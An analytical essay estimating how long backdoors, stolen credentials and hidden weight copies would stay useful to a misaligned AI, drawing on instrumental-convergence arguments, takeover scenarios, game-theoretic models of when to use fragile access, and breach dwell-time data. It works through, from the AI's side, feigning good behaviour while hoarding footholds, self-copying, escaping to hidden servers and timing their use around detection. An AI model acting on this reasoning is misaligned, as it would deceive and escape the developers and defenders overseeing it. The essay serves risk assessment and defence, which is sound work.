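# How long backdoors, stolen credentials and hidden model copies would stay useful to a misaligned AI

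## What footholds, stolen credentials and copied weights are, and why an AI might collect them

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers worry that if such a system could not yet seize control, it would behave well while gathering things that might help it do so later. A takeover asset is anything it could hold now for that purpose, such as money or human allies. Other takeover assets exist only on computers: unauthorised access to networks, stolen passwords and keys, and copies of the AI's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

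An intruder can lose assets on computers through routine maintenance, even if nobody has noticed the intrusion. An administrator who routinely changes a password shuts out a thief who stole the old one, and a company that retires an old server ends any secret access that ran through it. How long such assets last therefore affects how much an AI could gain by collecting them early, and how much ordinary maintenance protects defenders.

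### The assets and what ends them

A foothold is working unauthorised access to a computer or network. An intruder may get in through a flaw in a program or by logging in as somebody else, and may then leave a backdoor, which is software or a changed setting that lets them return without breaking in again. A credential is a secret, such as a password, that proves identity to a system. A session token is a temporary credential that a website gives to a browser after login, so that the user doesn't have to type the password on every page. An API key is a credential that a program presents when it uses another program's services. A system uses a signing key to mark tokens or software as genuine, and other systems check that mark before trusting them.

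A hidden copy is a set of model weights stored or run without the developer's knowledge. The evaluation organisation METR uses the broader term "rogue deployment" for AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment can run on the developer's own machines, without any theft of weights.

| Asset | What it is | What the holder can do | What it needs to stay useful | What ends it |
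|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network foothold | Working unauthorised access to a computer or network | Read files, run programs, reach neighbouring machines | A machine that stays in service and connected, and defenders who do not notice | Eviction; rebuilding or retiring the machine; a patch, if the access depends on the flaw |
| Short-lived token | A temporary pass issued after a login | Act as that user or program for a limited time | Renewal before it runs out | Expiry, often within hours or days; revocation |
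| Long-lived key | A password or API key with a distant expiry date or none | Use an account or service again and again | An owner who leaves the key and its permissions alone | Rotation; closing the account; cutting its permissions |
| Signing key | A secret that vouches for tokens or software | Produce tokens or software that other systems accept as genuine | Other systems' continued trust in the key | Replacing the key and withdrawing trust in the old one everywhere |
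| Weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Run the model outside its developer's controls | Storage, suitable hardware, knowledge of the model's design, concealment | Deletion of every copy; loss of the hardware; obsolescence |

In the table, eviction means removing an intruder's footholds and credentials from a network. Rotation means replacing a credential and revoking the old one, since a new credential does little good if the old one still works.

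The items in the table are not independent. Someone with a foothold can often read credentials stored on the machine, and those credentials may still work after the machine is cleaned. Tokens' short lifetimes hardly matter to someone with a stolen signing key, who can produce new ones. Dependence also works against the holder, because one event can end many footholds at once, which is called a common loss. A single patch can close the same flaw on thousands of machines, and an investigation that begins with one stolen key may turn up the rest.

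Copied weights differ from stolen credentials because no issuer can cancel them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how AI companies could protect their weights and counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the model without restriction. The architecture is the structure fixed before training, and the thief might infer it from the weights. Frontier models run to terabytes, which helps the defender because copying that much data is easier to notice. Once a copy is out, the defender has to find it or deprive it of hardware.

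### Why collect before there is a plan

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the general argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. None of this requires malice. The robot would resist being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off, and it would acquire resources because, as Omohundro said in a talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), having more space, time, energy and matter helps with almost any goal.

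In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of intermediate goals includes resource acquisition and self-preservation, but software that can copy itself exactly has little reason to protect any particular instance, provided that something with the same goals carries on. An agent could also use extra resources for backups and defences.

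Bostrom himself limited the claim. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful, or for one that competes with agents of similar power. His argument for unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligence without serious rivals. An AI that must steal access from organisations with working security teams is closer to his exceptions.

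J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, raises a more basic objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom treated as one: that something would be valuable to have, and that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure.

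Gallow then asked what can be predicted about an ideally rational agent whose desires are drawn at random. Each possible way the world could turn out gets a desirability score, drawn independently and with the same average. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, but a bias appears with three or more. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected value is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. The square root is 1 for an option with one certain outcome and about 0.71 for an option with two equally likely outcomes. An option with a wider spread is more likely to rank best or worst, so the agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance.

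He found two further biases, one towards keeping its present desires and one towards choices that leave more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources as such. These results give mixed support for expecting an AI to steal access. Access to many networks would presumably keep more choices open, but a theft might be discovered, so it leaves more to chance than doing the assigned work.

However, the case for takeover assets does not depend on the AI's desires being random. It assumes an AI that already wants control but does not know which route to it will open up, so the assets need to be useful across many plans, not across many possible final goals. Suppose exactly one of four plans will become feasible, and each is equally likely. A tool that adds 20 percentage points to one plan's chance of success adds 5 points on average, while a foothold that adds 8 points to every plan adds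 8. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an undecided agent would favour assets that help with many plans, as long as the foothold still works when the time comes.

### Writers who name these assets

Omohundro's chess robot breaks into machines, and later writers said more about what an AI would use that access for. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asked whether they could succeed with roughly human abilities. He thought they could, largely because there could be so many of them. On his assumptions, the computing power that trained the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

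Karnofsky sketched two situations. In the first, people build AI systems in huge numbers, and the systems mostly behave themselves while they wait for an opportunity. Until then, they need property where nobody can shut them down. They could get it by exploiting security holes in the servers they already run on, so that the company sees useful work while they do something else, or by secretly running on other people's hardware. Among the ways AIs could gain the upper hand, Karnofsky also listed infiltrating computer systems worldwide, deeply enough to disable or control most of other people's equipment, and he mentioned robots manufactured with back-doors. In the second situation, people build very few such systems, and a single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money for more. Karnofsky called this material necessarily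 speculative. He was arguing that shutting down servers is not a dependable defence, and he did not estimate how long an AI would keep control of infiltrated equipment.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, does raise the question of time. In its fictional January 2027, an invented company's safety team finds that a model named Agent-2 could, if it escaped, plan and carry out hacks of AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection and use the resulting "secure base" to pursue whatever other goals it had. The scenario adds that how effectively it would do so "as weeks roll by is unknown and in doubt". The finding concerns Agent-2's ability, and the scenario leaves open whether it would want to do any of this.

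Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) is an alternative to the AI 2027 scenario in which self-replicating AI systems multiply to about 100,000 instances. Governments set up teams to hunt them, and many of the most harmful fail to conceal their activities and are shut down. A stronger model then leaks and replaces most of the remaining population within about a month. The figures are fictional, but a hidden copy can lose its usefulness this way without anyone finding it. Another of Ånestrand's posts, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, compares escape scenarios, including one in which an AI slips undetected onto the internet from an insecure cloud server.

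By September 2026 the general idea had appeared in the news. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said that a powerful rogue AI could in theory evade oversight, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. None of these writers had data on how long the access would last.

### Decay, exposure and two ways of counting time

An AI can lose access to somebody else's network any day because of something the owner does, whereas money loses value slowly and knowledge of chemistry does not expire. The loss rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that the holder loses an asset it still has. If the foothold has only an even chance of working when the AI needs it, its value falls from 8 points to 4, and the single-purpose tool becomes the better acquisition, provided the tool lasts. There are formal models of whether an AI should use fragile access at once or hold it for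 a better moment.

Unlike honest savings, a foothold can be discovered and may reveal the AI behind it, leading its developer to investigate, retrain it or shut it down. Suppose the AI had a 30 per cent chance of eventual success without the foothold and 34 per cent with it, provided it stayed undiscovered. If taking and holding the foothold carries a 5 per cent risk of a discovery that ends any chance of success, the overall chance is 0.95 × 34, or 32.3 per cent, and a little over half of the gain remains. At a risk of about 12 per cent, the gain is gone. An AI that already has good prospects has more to lose from discovery, so the same foothold is less worthwhile for it.

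Breach investigators usually publish dwell time, the time from an intruder's first access to detection. But access lifetime, the time from gaining access to losing it, is what matters to the holder of a takeover asset. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. An intruder enters a company's network on 3 March and copies a long-lived key. Investigators detect the intrusion on 2 June and, after four weeks of tracing it, remove every foothold on 30 June. They overlook the key, which works until a routine rotation on 15 September. Dwell time was 91 days, but the footholds lasted 119 days and the key lasted 196.

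Access can also end before anyone detects the intrusion. If the company had replaced the affected server in April, access through that server would have ended then, even though investigators found the traces only in June. An intrusion that nobody ever detects has no dwell time to report, so dwell-time statistics omit it, however long it lasted.

### State-sponsored intruders as the reference class

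A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate an unfamiliar one. For an AI that collects access and waits, the natural candidates are advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded groups of intruders, usually working for a state, who choose a target and try to stay inside it unnoticed. Such a group may spend a year in a network with no aim except to keep its access. Ransomware gangs are a poorer match because they must reveal themselves to be paid, so the length of their stay depends on when they choose to do so. *AI 2027* also draws on human spies, and assumes that Chinese intelligence would have compromised the fictional company for years before stealing the weights.

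Human intrusions are an imperfect comparison because an AI working inside an organisation does not have to break in. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) compares it with employees like Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who had authorised access to the secrets he passed on, and notes that some human insiders hid what they were doing for decades. The distinction between human and AI intrusions is also becoming less clear, since state-associated groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations, according to AI companies' security analyses summarised in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

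The word "persistence" is easy to misread because its meaning varies by field. In computer security, it means keeping access to a system through interruptions such as a restart or a changed password. In formal models, it can mean that an asset survives from one period to the next. AI developers also use it for a model's tendency to keep trying at a task, and a model can be very persistent in this sense but still lose its access to a network within an hour.

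## Mathematical models of access that can be lost at any time

The simplest model of how long access lasts has one parameter, a constant loss rate λ. Because the rate is constant, a foothold that has lasted a year is as likely to be lost in the next month as one gained yesterday. The probability that a foothold still works after time t is e^(−λt). Its half-life, the time it has a 50% chance of outlasting, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. The average lifetime is 1/λ, which is longer than the half-life because a few footholds last a very long time.

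Breach investigators have reported median dwell times of 14 and 122 days. Dwell time is measured only until detection, so treating these medians as half-lives of access assumes that access also ends at detection, which may not be true.

| Assumed half-life | Average lifetime | Still works after 90 days | Still works after 365 days | Still works when an opportunity comes (average wait one year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
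| 14 days | 20 days | about 1% | about zero | about 5% |
| 122 days | 176 days | about 60% | about 13% | about 33% |

The last column concerns an AI waiting for an opportunity that could come at any time. If opportunities arrive at a constant rate μ, the chance that one comes before the foothold fails is μ/(μ + λ). The foothold in the earlier example, worth 8 percentage points if it works, is then worth 2.6 points with the longer half-life and 0.4 with the shorter one. A single-purpose tool that never decays is worth 5. The foothold would need a half-life of about 14 months to match the tool.

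### Many footholds at once

An AI could collect many footholds so that losing one matters less. Suppose it has twenty, each with a half-life of 122 days, and the losses are independent. Each foothold then has a 12.6 per cent chance of still working after a year. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − (1 − 0.126)^20, or about 93 per cent, and on average two or three remain.

The AI's chance of keeping the access it needs depends heavily on whether its footholds are interchangeable. If any three are enough, the probability that it still has three after a year is just under one half. If it needs footholds in three specific networks, the probability that all three remain is 0.126³, or about 0.2 per cent.

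The chance that all twenty last 90 days is 0.6^20, or about 0.004 per cent, and the first is lost after about nine days on average. If the first is lost because somebody has noticed the intruder, the others may soon be lost too.

The calculation so far leaves out common losses, in which one event ends many footholds at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance each year of an event that ends all of them. The chance that at least one of the twenty survives the year then falls from 93 per cent to about 47 per cent. Having forty footholds raises it only to just under 50 per cent, and adding more cannot raise it above 50.

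Assuming a fixed 50 per cent still favours the intruder, because a larger collection gives investigators more places to start. Suppose that one loss in ten is a discovery, and that each discovery leads investigators to all the other footholds. Over a year, a single foothold escapes discovery with probability 0.913 and is lost without being discovered with probability 0.787. The chance that n footholds all escape discovery and at least one still works is 0.913^n − 0.787^n. This peaks at about 34 per cent with six or seven footholds and falls to about 15 per cent with twenty. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but for any such figure there is a size beyond which adding footholds lowers the intruder's chance of keeping access.

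Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) reasoned similarly about stolen keys in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. If the defender detects the theft of any one key with probability q, the chance of detecting a theft of n keys is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at one in 10,000, a thief who takes 10,000 keys faces a 63 per cent chance of detection. In their model, detection makes all the stolen keys worthless, so taking more than 10,000 lowers the expected value of the theft.

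An AI might also replace the footholds it loses. If it gains r new footholds per unit of time and loses each at rate λ, the number it holds, N, changes at the rate r − λN and settles at r/λ, where gains equal losses. At one new foothold a week, N settles at about 25 if the half-life is 122 days, but only about 3 if it is 14 days. To keep 20 footholds, the AI would need about 41 new ones a year with the 122-day half-life and about 360 with the 14-day one. If each new intrusion carried a 1 per cent risk of exposing the AI, the risk of exposure over the year would be 34 per cent in the first case and 97 per cent in the second.

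Armed forces face the same upkeep. RAND's *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* estimates that keeping at least five working weapons would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years, or roughly $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide because RAND's researchers were unsure how long the underlying flaws would last and how complex the weapons would be.

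### When to use an asset that may not survive its use

Using a foothold can reveal it, so an intruder has to choose between using it now and waiting for a possibly larger gain. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for the holder of a "resource", meaning any way of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers, including help from an insider.

In each period the holder learns the current stakes s, the gain from using the resource now. It knows only how likely each level of future stakes is. The resource survives to the next period with probability S if the holder uses it and P if the holder does not. Axelrod and Iliev call S "stealth" and P "persistence". A discount factor w makes later gains count for less, and V is the value of having the resource at the start of a period, before the stakes are known.

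Using the resource now yields s plus whatever it is worth afterwards, s + wSV. Holding it yields wPV. The holder should therefore act when

s > w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the expected future value that the holder risks by acting. Axelrod and Iliev found the best threshold, T, by calculating V for each candidate and choosing the one with the highest V. Their equation for V replaces s with G(T), the average gain when the stakes reach the threshold.

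V depends on the threshold, so the two must be solved together. Let the stakes be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and set w = 1. A holder who always takes the better option gets SV plus the larger of s and T, where T = (P − S)V. The average of the larger of s and T is (1 + T²)/2, so (1 − S)V = (1 + T²)/2. Substituting V = T/(P − S) gives a quadratic equation in T.

With S = 0.2 and P = 0.8, the threshold is about 0.45, and the holder acts in 55 per cent of the periods in which it still has the resource. Increasing P to 0.95 raises the threshold to about 0.70, so the holder acts in only 30 per cent of those periods. Better stealth lowers the threshold, to about 0.27 when S is 0.6 and P is 0.8, because the holder is then less likely to lose the resource by acting.

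For monthly periods, the assumed half-lives of 122 and 14 days give P = 0.84 and P = 0.23, respectively. With S = 0.2, the corresponding thresholds are about 0.50 and 0.02. An AI whose access has a 14-day half-life has almost no reason to wait before using it, and little reason to steal access that it can't use productively right away.

Discounting has the same effect as an extra risk of loss, because w appears only in the products wP and wS. At w = 0.9, the threshold for P = 0.95 falls from 0.70 to 0.53. An AI that expected its developer to retrain or replace it soon would be in much the same position as one whose footholds were about to fail.

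Axelrod and Iliev also varied the distribution of stakes. If the stakes are constant, as they roughly are for a thief with stolen card numbers, the best policy is to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible. If a few rare events matter far more than the rest, it is better to wait for higher stakes. They therefore warned defenders that an organisation should not judge its exposure by the attacks it sees in quiet times, because a capable intruder may be saving its access for a crisis.

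Their historical cases support the model less than they might seem to. One was Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four zero-day exploits, which use flaws that have no public fix. Axelrod and Iliev inferred that its persistence was low and judged that its makers were right to use it at once. If a weapon needs four flaws and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year, the weapon has a 66 per cent chance. Another case did not involve computers. In 2010 China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare-earth materials, cut off the supply during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. The model suggests that China should have saved this leverage for something more important.

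Nobody measured P, S or the stakes beforehand in any of these cases. A case that fits the model counts as an illustration of it, and one that doesn't, as in 2010, counts as a mistake by the decision-maker. The inequality is sound reasoning about incentives, but the cases are weak evidence that states follow it.

### Repeated theft and scheduled resets

The models so far have treated the defender only as a source of losses at some rate. In *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a game devised at RSA Laboratories, the defender chooses when to act. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, which might be a password, a key or a whole network. Either can take control at any time by making a move, which has a fixed cost. The attacker moves by breaking in, and the defender moves by resetting the resource, such as by reinstalling a machine or rotating a key. Neither sees the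 other's moves, and a player discovers who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the cost of its moves.

The main result for regular schedules is that frequent enough resets drive out an attacker who is only after profit, even if the defender never detects an intrusion. Suppose the defender resets every δ days, and the attacker breaks in less often and doesn't know when the resets happen. Each break-in then gives the attacker control for δ/2 days on average. If breaking in costs as much as k days of control are worth, the attacker loses money whenever δ/2 is less than k, so the defender can make break-ins unprofitable by resetting more often than every 2k days.

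Whether this is worth doing depends on the relative costs. Suppose a reset costs the equivalent of one day of control and a break-in costs ten. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its schedule alone, the defender resets every 20 days and the attacker breaks in every 200. The attacker then has control 5 per cent of the time, which just covers the cost of its break-ins. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend lowering the cost of resets, for instance by running servers as virtual machines, which an administrator can restore from a clean copy in minutes.

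A thief who knows that a company changes its passwords every 90 days can steal the new password just after each change and keep nearly continuous control. A thief who steals at a random moment keeps access for 45 days on average. In the model, regular resets with a random starting date are best against an attacker who receives no information, but randomly timed resets are better against one who learns when the last reset happened. Bowers and colleagues therefore called the common 90-day password rule a poor strategy and recommended random intervals.

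Resetting a password at random times gives limited protection when stealing it again is cheap. Bowers and colleagues put the cost of a reset at about $17, the value of controlling an email account at $2 a day, and the price of a stolen password at $4 to $30. At $4, the defender's best random schedule averages 289 days between resets, and the attacker still makes about $1.77 a day after costs. At $20 or more, resets every ten days or so are enough to make the attacker give up. Some of these figures were chosen for illustration, but the sharp change between the two outcomes comes from the structure of the game.

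Their key-rotation example is closer to an organisation defending its network. A company has 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year to a thief, and an intrusion that steals them all costs $10,000, which is what the thief would gain from three months of control. Rotating the keys every three months deters a thief who can time the theft to just after a rotation, while six months is short enough if the thief can't. If a cloud provider has a small chance of noticing each stolen key, rotating every 248 days deters even the thief who can time the theft.

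The deterrence result depends on k, the cost of a break-in relative to the value of control. A misaligned AI may value control for reasons unrelated to the resale price of documents. If a day of access were worth a hundred times as much to it, the three-month interval would shrink to less than a day. Frequent rotation would still reduce how long anything the AI had stolen stayed useful, but a defender could not count on the AI to stop trying.

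FlipIt also rewards players for the share of time they are in control, whereas an AI waiting for an opportunity needs access at one moment. If that moment comes at random, the share of time in control equals the chance of having access then, so an intruder who has control 5 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance. If the AI can foresee or choose the moment, it can break in shortly beforehand, and earlier resets will have done little except make it break in again.

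Another simplification favours the defender, because every reset in the basic game restores full control. In practice, a new password does little good if a backdoor remains on the machine where people type it. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several resources, because real systems have many parts that an intruder can target.

### Whether cyber weapons are unusually short-lived

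Some political scientists who study cyber conflict argue that cyber weapons are transitory in a way that other weapons are not. A warhead can be maintained for decades, and it still works after an enemy learns that it exists. A cyber weapon is useful only from the discovery of the flaw it depends on until the target installs a fix, which may come because a stranger found and reported the same flaw.

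On this account, how long a cyberweapon stays useful depends on the kind of flaw, the route into the target, the program that does the damage, and the skill of both sides. A flaw in a chip is usually harder to repair than one in a browser, and a program that spreads widely is more likely to attract attention. The argument implies that great powers have an advantage, because they have the resources to keep replacing what they lose. It may also help explain why states use their capabilities much more often for espionage than for attack.

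Some strategists argue that a weapon that works only once should be saved for the moment of greatest need. Others argue that an owner whose weapon may stop working tomorrow is tempted to strike today. The inequality in the previous model allows for both views. A low S favors waiting and a low P favors striking early, so the best timing depends on the gap between S and P.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private collection of zero-day exploits. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and the chance that someone else would find the same flaw in the first 90 days was under 1 per cent. The Intercept (2017) reported that other people also found about 6 per cent of the flaws in a typical year and 40 per cent over the collection's full 14 years.

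These figures count only flaws that became public. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept that critics of government stockpiles worry instead about overlap with flaws that rival states and criminals have found and kept secret. Lawfare added that the collection is small and may be unusual. For an intruder's planning, however, public discovery is the more relevant measure, because a rival who keeps the flaw secret does not cause anyone to fix it.

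A cyberweapon also stays useful for a time after an attack is discovered. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the target must notice the attack, work out which flaw it used, and write and install a fix. In the meantime the attacker can use the weapon again, perhaps against somebody else. *Cyber Warfare* treats the network of controlled machines behind a cyberweapon as its main element, and such a network can outlast any single program that runs on it. Intruders also need zero-days less than the debate suggests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies still rely mainly on known exploits, which work against targets that have not installed the fix.

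The replies show that not all exploits expire quickly, but they show much less about how long footholds last. A flaw may stay secret for seven years even if the machine that an intruder entered through it goes out of service within a week. A long-lived exploit gives its owner an easy way back in, which raises r in the steady-stock formula without lowering λ.

### Which assumptions change the answers most

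The assumption of a constant loss rate can be partly checked against data on exploit lifetimes. If exploits with an average life of seven years failed at a constant rate, a quarter would fail within 2.0 years and a quarter would last beyond 9.7 years. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the actual figures as 1.5 and 9.5 years. These are close to the predicted values, although somewhat more exploits fail early than a constant rate implies.

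A mixture of fragile and durable assets would be expected to produce early failures of this kind, and it can greatly change forecasts over a year or more. Suppose half of an AI's footholds have a half-life of 14 days and the other half 122 days. The median lifetime across all of them is about 35 days. A forecast based only on that median and a constant rate of loss would predict that fewer than 0.1 per cent of footholds last a year. The true figure is about 6 per cent, nearly all of them from the durable half. The median is therefore a poor guide to the footholds that matter most to an AI with a long wait ahead of it. A foothold in this mixture that has already lasted 90 days has a 21 per cent chance of reaching a year, compared with 6 per cent at the start.

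Whether footholds are lost independently matters mainly when the AI has many of them. If losses are independent, adding more moderately durable footholds makes it almost certain that at least one survives. If there are also common losses, in which one event removes many footholds at once, the chance that any survives has a ceiling that depends on how widely defenders search once they have found something. A wrong estimate of the loss rate λ changes how many footholds the AI needs, but a wrong assumption about common losses can mean that no number is enough.

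Knowing the stakes matters most when opportunities are rare, as opportunities for takeover presumably would be. Suppose that one month in twenty, on average, offers a gain of 1 and the others offer nothing, with P = 0.95 and S = 0.2. A foothold is then worth about 0.57 to an AI that can recognise the right month and wait for it, but about 0.06 to an AI that cannot tell the months apart and so gains nothing by waiting.

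AI may raise or lower the loss rates that all these models take as given. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects of AI on cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

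## Dwell-time statistics from breach investigations

The medians of 14 and 122 days in the calculations above come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, investigates breaches for paying clients, and its consultants spent more than 500,000 hours doing so in 2025. It counts dwell time up to detection, as is usual, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports* (2026). The 14-day figure is the median across all cases, up from 11 days in 2024.

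Espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days. Mandiant found that the spies often settled in devices such as routers, which usually lack standard monitoring tools. Cases involving North Korean IT workers, who use stolen or invented identities to get hired for technical jobs abroad, had the same median. Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says in its *Global Incident Response Report 2025* that employers find these workers hard to detect because their access is genuine and they do the work they were hired for.

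Compared with 2024, slightly fewer intrusions were detected within a week, and more took between a week and six months to detect. Some intruders stayed for over a year, and cases involving one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, averaged 393 days. The median would be the same however far these long cases exceeded it.

The victim organisation found the first evidence itself in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Outsiders alerted the victim in 34 per cent, and the intruders made themselves known in the other 14 per cent. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that the median dwell time was about nine days when the victim found the intrusion. When an outsider reported it, the median was 25 days, up from 11 a year earlier. The overall median rose in a year when victims found more of the intrusions themselves.

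Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a post announcing the figures, wrote that the rise probably reflected intruders' growing skill, particularly at evading defences. In the report itself, Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. A larger share of espionage cases would raise the median even if no intruder had become better at hiding. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the intruder groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent. But one group can be behind many cases, so these shares do not measure how much the mix of cases changed.

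### Why the median fell over a decade

The median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a news summary. It is now about a tenth of that. Defenders have become better at noticing intruders, but criminals have also changed in ways that would shorten dwell time even if defenders had not improved.

The growth of ransomware is one such change, because a ransom demand ends the dwell time. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the intruders.

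An invented example shows how much the mix of cases can affect the median. Suppose a firm investigates seven intrusions in a year. Five are espionage, with dwell times of 60, 90, 122, 200 and 400 days, and two are thefts by criminals, with dwell times of 20 and 30 days. The median, or middle value, is 90 days. Some years later the firm has seven cases just like these, plus eight ransomware attacks with dwell times of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 days. The median of all fifteen cases is 9 days, a fall of 90 per cent, but the median for espionage is still 122 days. If the two shortest ransomware cases then disappear from the caseload, the median rises to 20 days, even though the skill of attackers and defenders has not changed.

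Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), another security company's annual study, shows the same difference between ransomware and other intrusions. Among cases that Sophos' incident response team handled, the median dwell time was five days overall and six days without ransomware. The gap was wider in the previous edition, where the median for response cases was four days with ransomware and 11.5 days without it, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025).

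However, ransomware does not fully explain why the median is so low today. It accounted for only 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security. Even if every one of those attacks had a dwell time below the median, excluding them would raise the median only to the current 57th percentile, the dwell time that 57 per cent of all cases do not exceed.

Dwell times have fallen partly because thieves work faster. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives a median of two days from break-in to data theft in 2025. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. Theft may also give the intruder away. Sophos found that data theft came about 79 hours after an attack began and less than two hours before the attack was detected. If this is typical, much of the apparent improvement in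 detection depends on intruders doing something conspicuous. An AI that was only collecting access for later would have less reason to do so.

### Results from other firms

Other investigators report shorter medians than Mandiant, but they have different clients.

| Source | Cases | Clients | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Investigations during 2025, over 500,000 hours of work | More than 16 industries, with high-tech firms the largest group | 14 days; 122 for espionage |
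| Unit 42 | Over 500 major attacks in 2024 | Large organisations in 38 countries | 7 days |
| Sophos | 661 selected cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | 84 per cent have fewer than 1,000 employees | 3 days |

Unit 42 defines dwell time almost exactly as Mandiant does. The median it reports fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and 7 in 2024. The two-day figure in its 2026 report measures the time to data theft, which can happen well before detection, so it does not show a further fall in dwell time.

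In the Sophos study, 69 per cent of cases came from customers who pay the company to monitor their networks. The median dwell time was two days for these customers and five for those who called in the response team. Monitoring probably does speed up detection, but the comparison can't show by how much, because monitored customers may have better security in other ways, and their alarms may bring in minor incidents that other companies would never have reported.

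The sample has also changed from year to year. SecurityBrief UK reported that the Sophos median fell from four days to two because the company had added cases from the customers it monitors. The median for response cases alone was seven days in that edition and five days a year later, while the median for all cases rose from two days to three. By then, Sophos had also begun to sell its investigators' time by the hour so that customers could afford smaller investigations. Sophos suspects that this is why attempted email fraud increased fourfold in its data.

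All three firms sell investigation or monitoring services, and their reports help to advertise those services. Long dwell times help to sell searches for hidden intruders, and short dwell times among monitored customers help to sell monitoring. This commercial interest doesn't push the figures consistently in one direction, but it is a reason to prefer data that readers can check, such as the redacted version of its dataset that Sophos publishes.

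For an AI that steals access and waits, the espionage median of 122 days is more relevant than the overall medians, but it covers only intrusions by human spies against one firm's clients in one year. Kutscher wrote that human and systemic failures were still behind the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025, and that AI was not yet the direct cause of breaches.

### Cases and days that go uncounted

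The median dwell time is lower when undetected intrusions are left out. Suppose defenders never detect a third of espionage intrusions. When they have found half of all intrusions, they have found three-quarters of those they will ever detect, so the median for all intrusions is the 75th percentile of the detected ones. If the detected cases have a median of 122 days and a constant daily chance of discovery, their 75th percentile is 244 days. If defenders miss more than half of all intrusions, the typical intrusion is never detected and there is no median time to detection.

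Intrusions that defenders will detect later are also missing, which lowers the median further if intrusions are becoming more common. Those detected this year after a few days began recently, when more intrusions were starting than two years ago, so short dwell times are overrepresented. Suppose the number of new espionage intrusions doubles every year and each undetected intrusion has the same chance of being detected on any given day. An observed median of 122 days would then imply a true median of about 183 days, since 1/122 − 1/365 is about 1/183. If intrusions were becoming rarer, the observed median would be too high.

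Investigators often can't establish when a long intrusion began. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, and Kutscher warned that this hides how the intruder got in when a stay lasts nearly 400 days. If investigators date such an intrusion from the oldest surviving log entry, they would record 90 days instead of nearly 400. If they leave the case out because its start is unknown, the sample loses one of its longest stays. Either way, the statistics understate how long intruders stay. Some intruders make the start even harder to date by clearing logs and disguising when they changed files.

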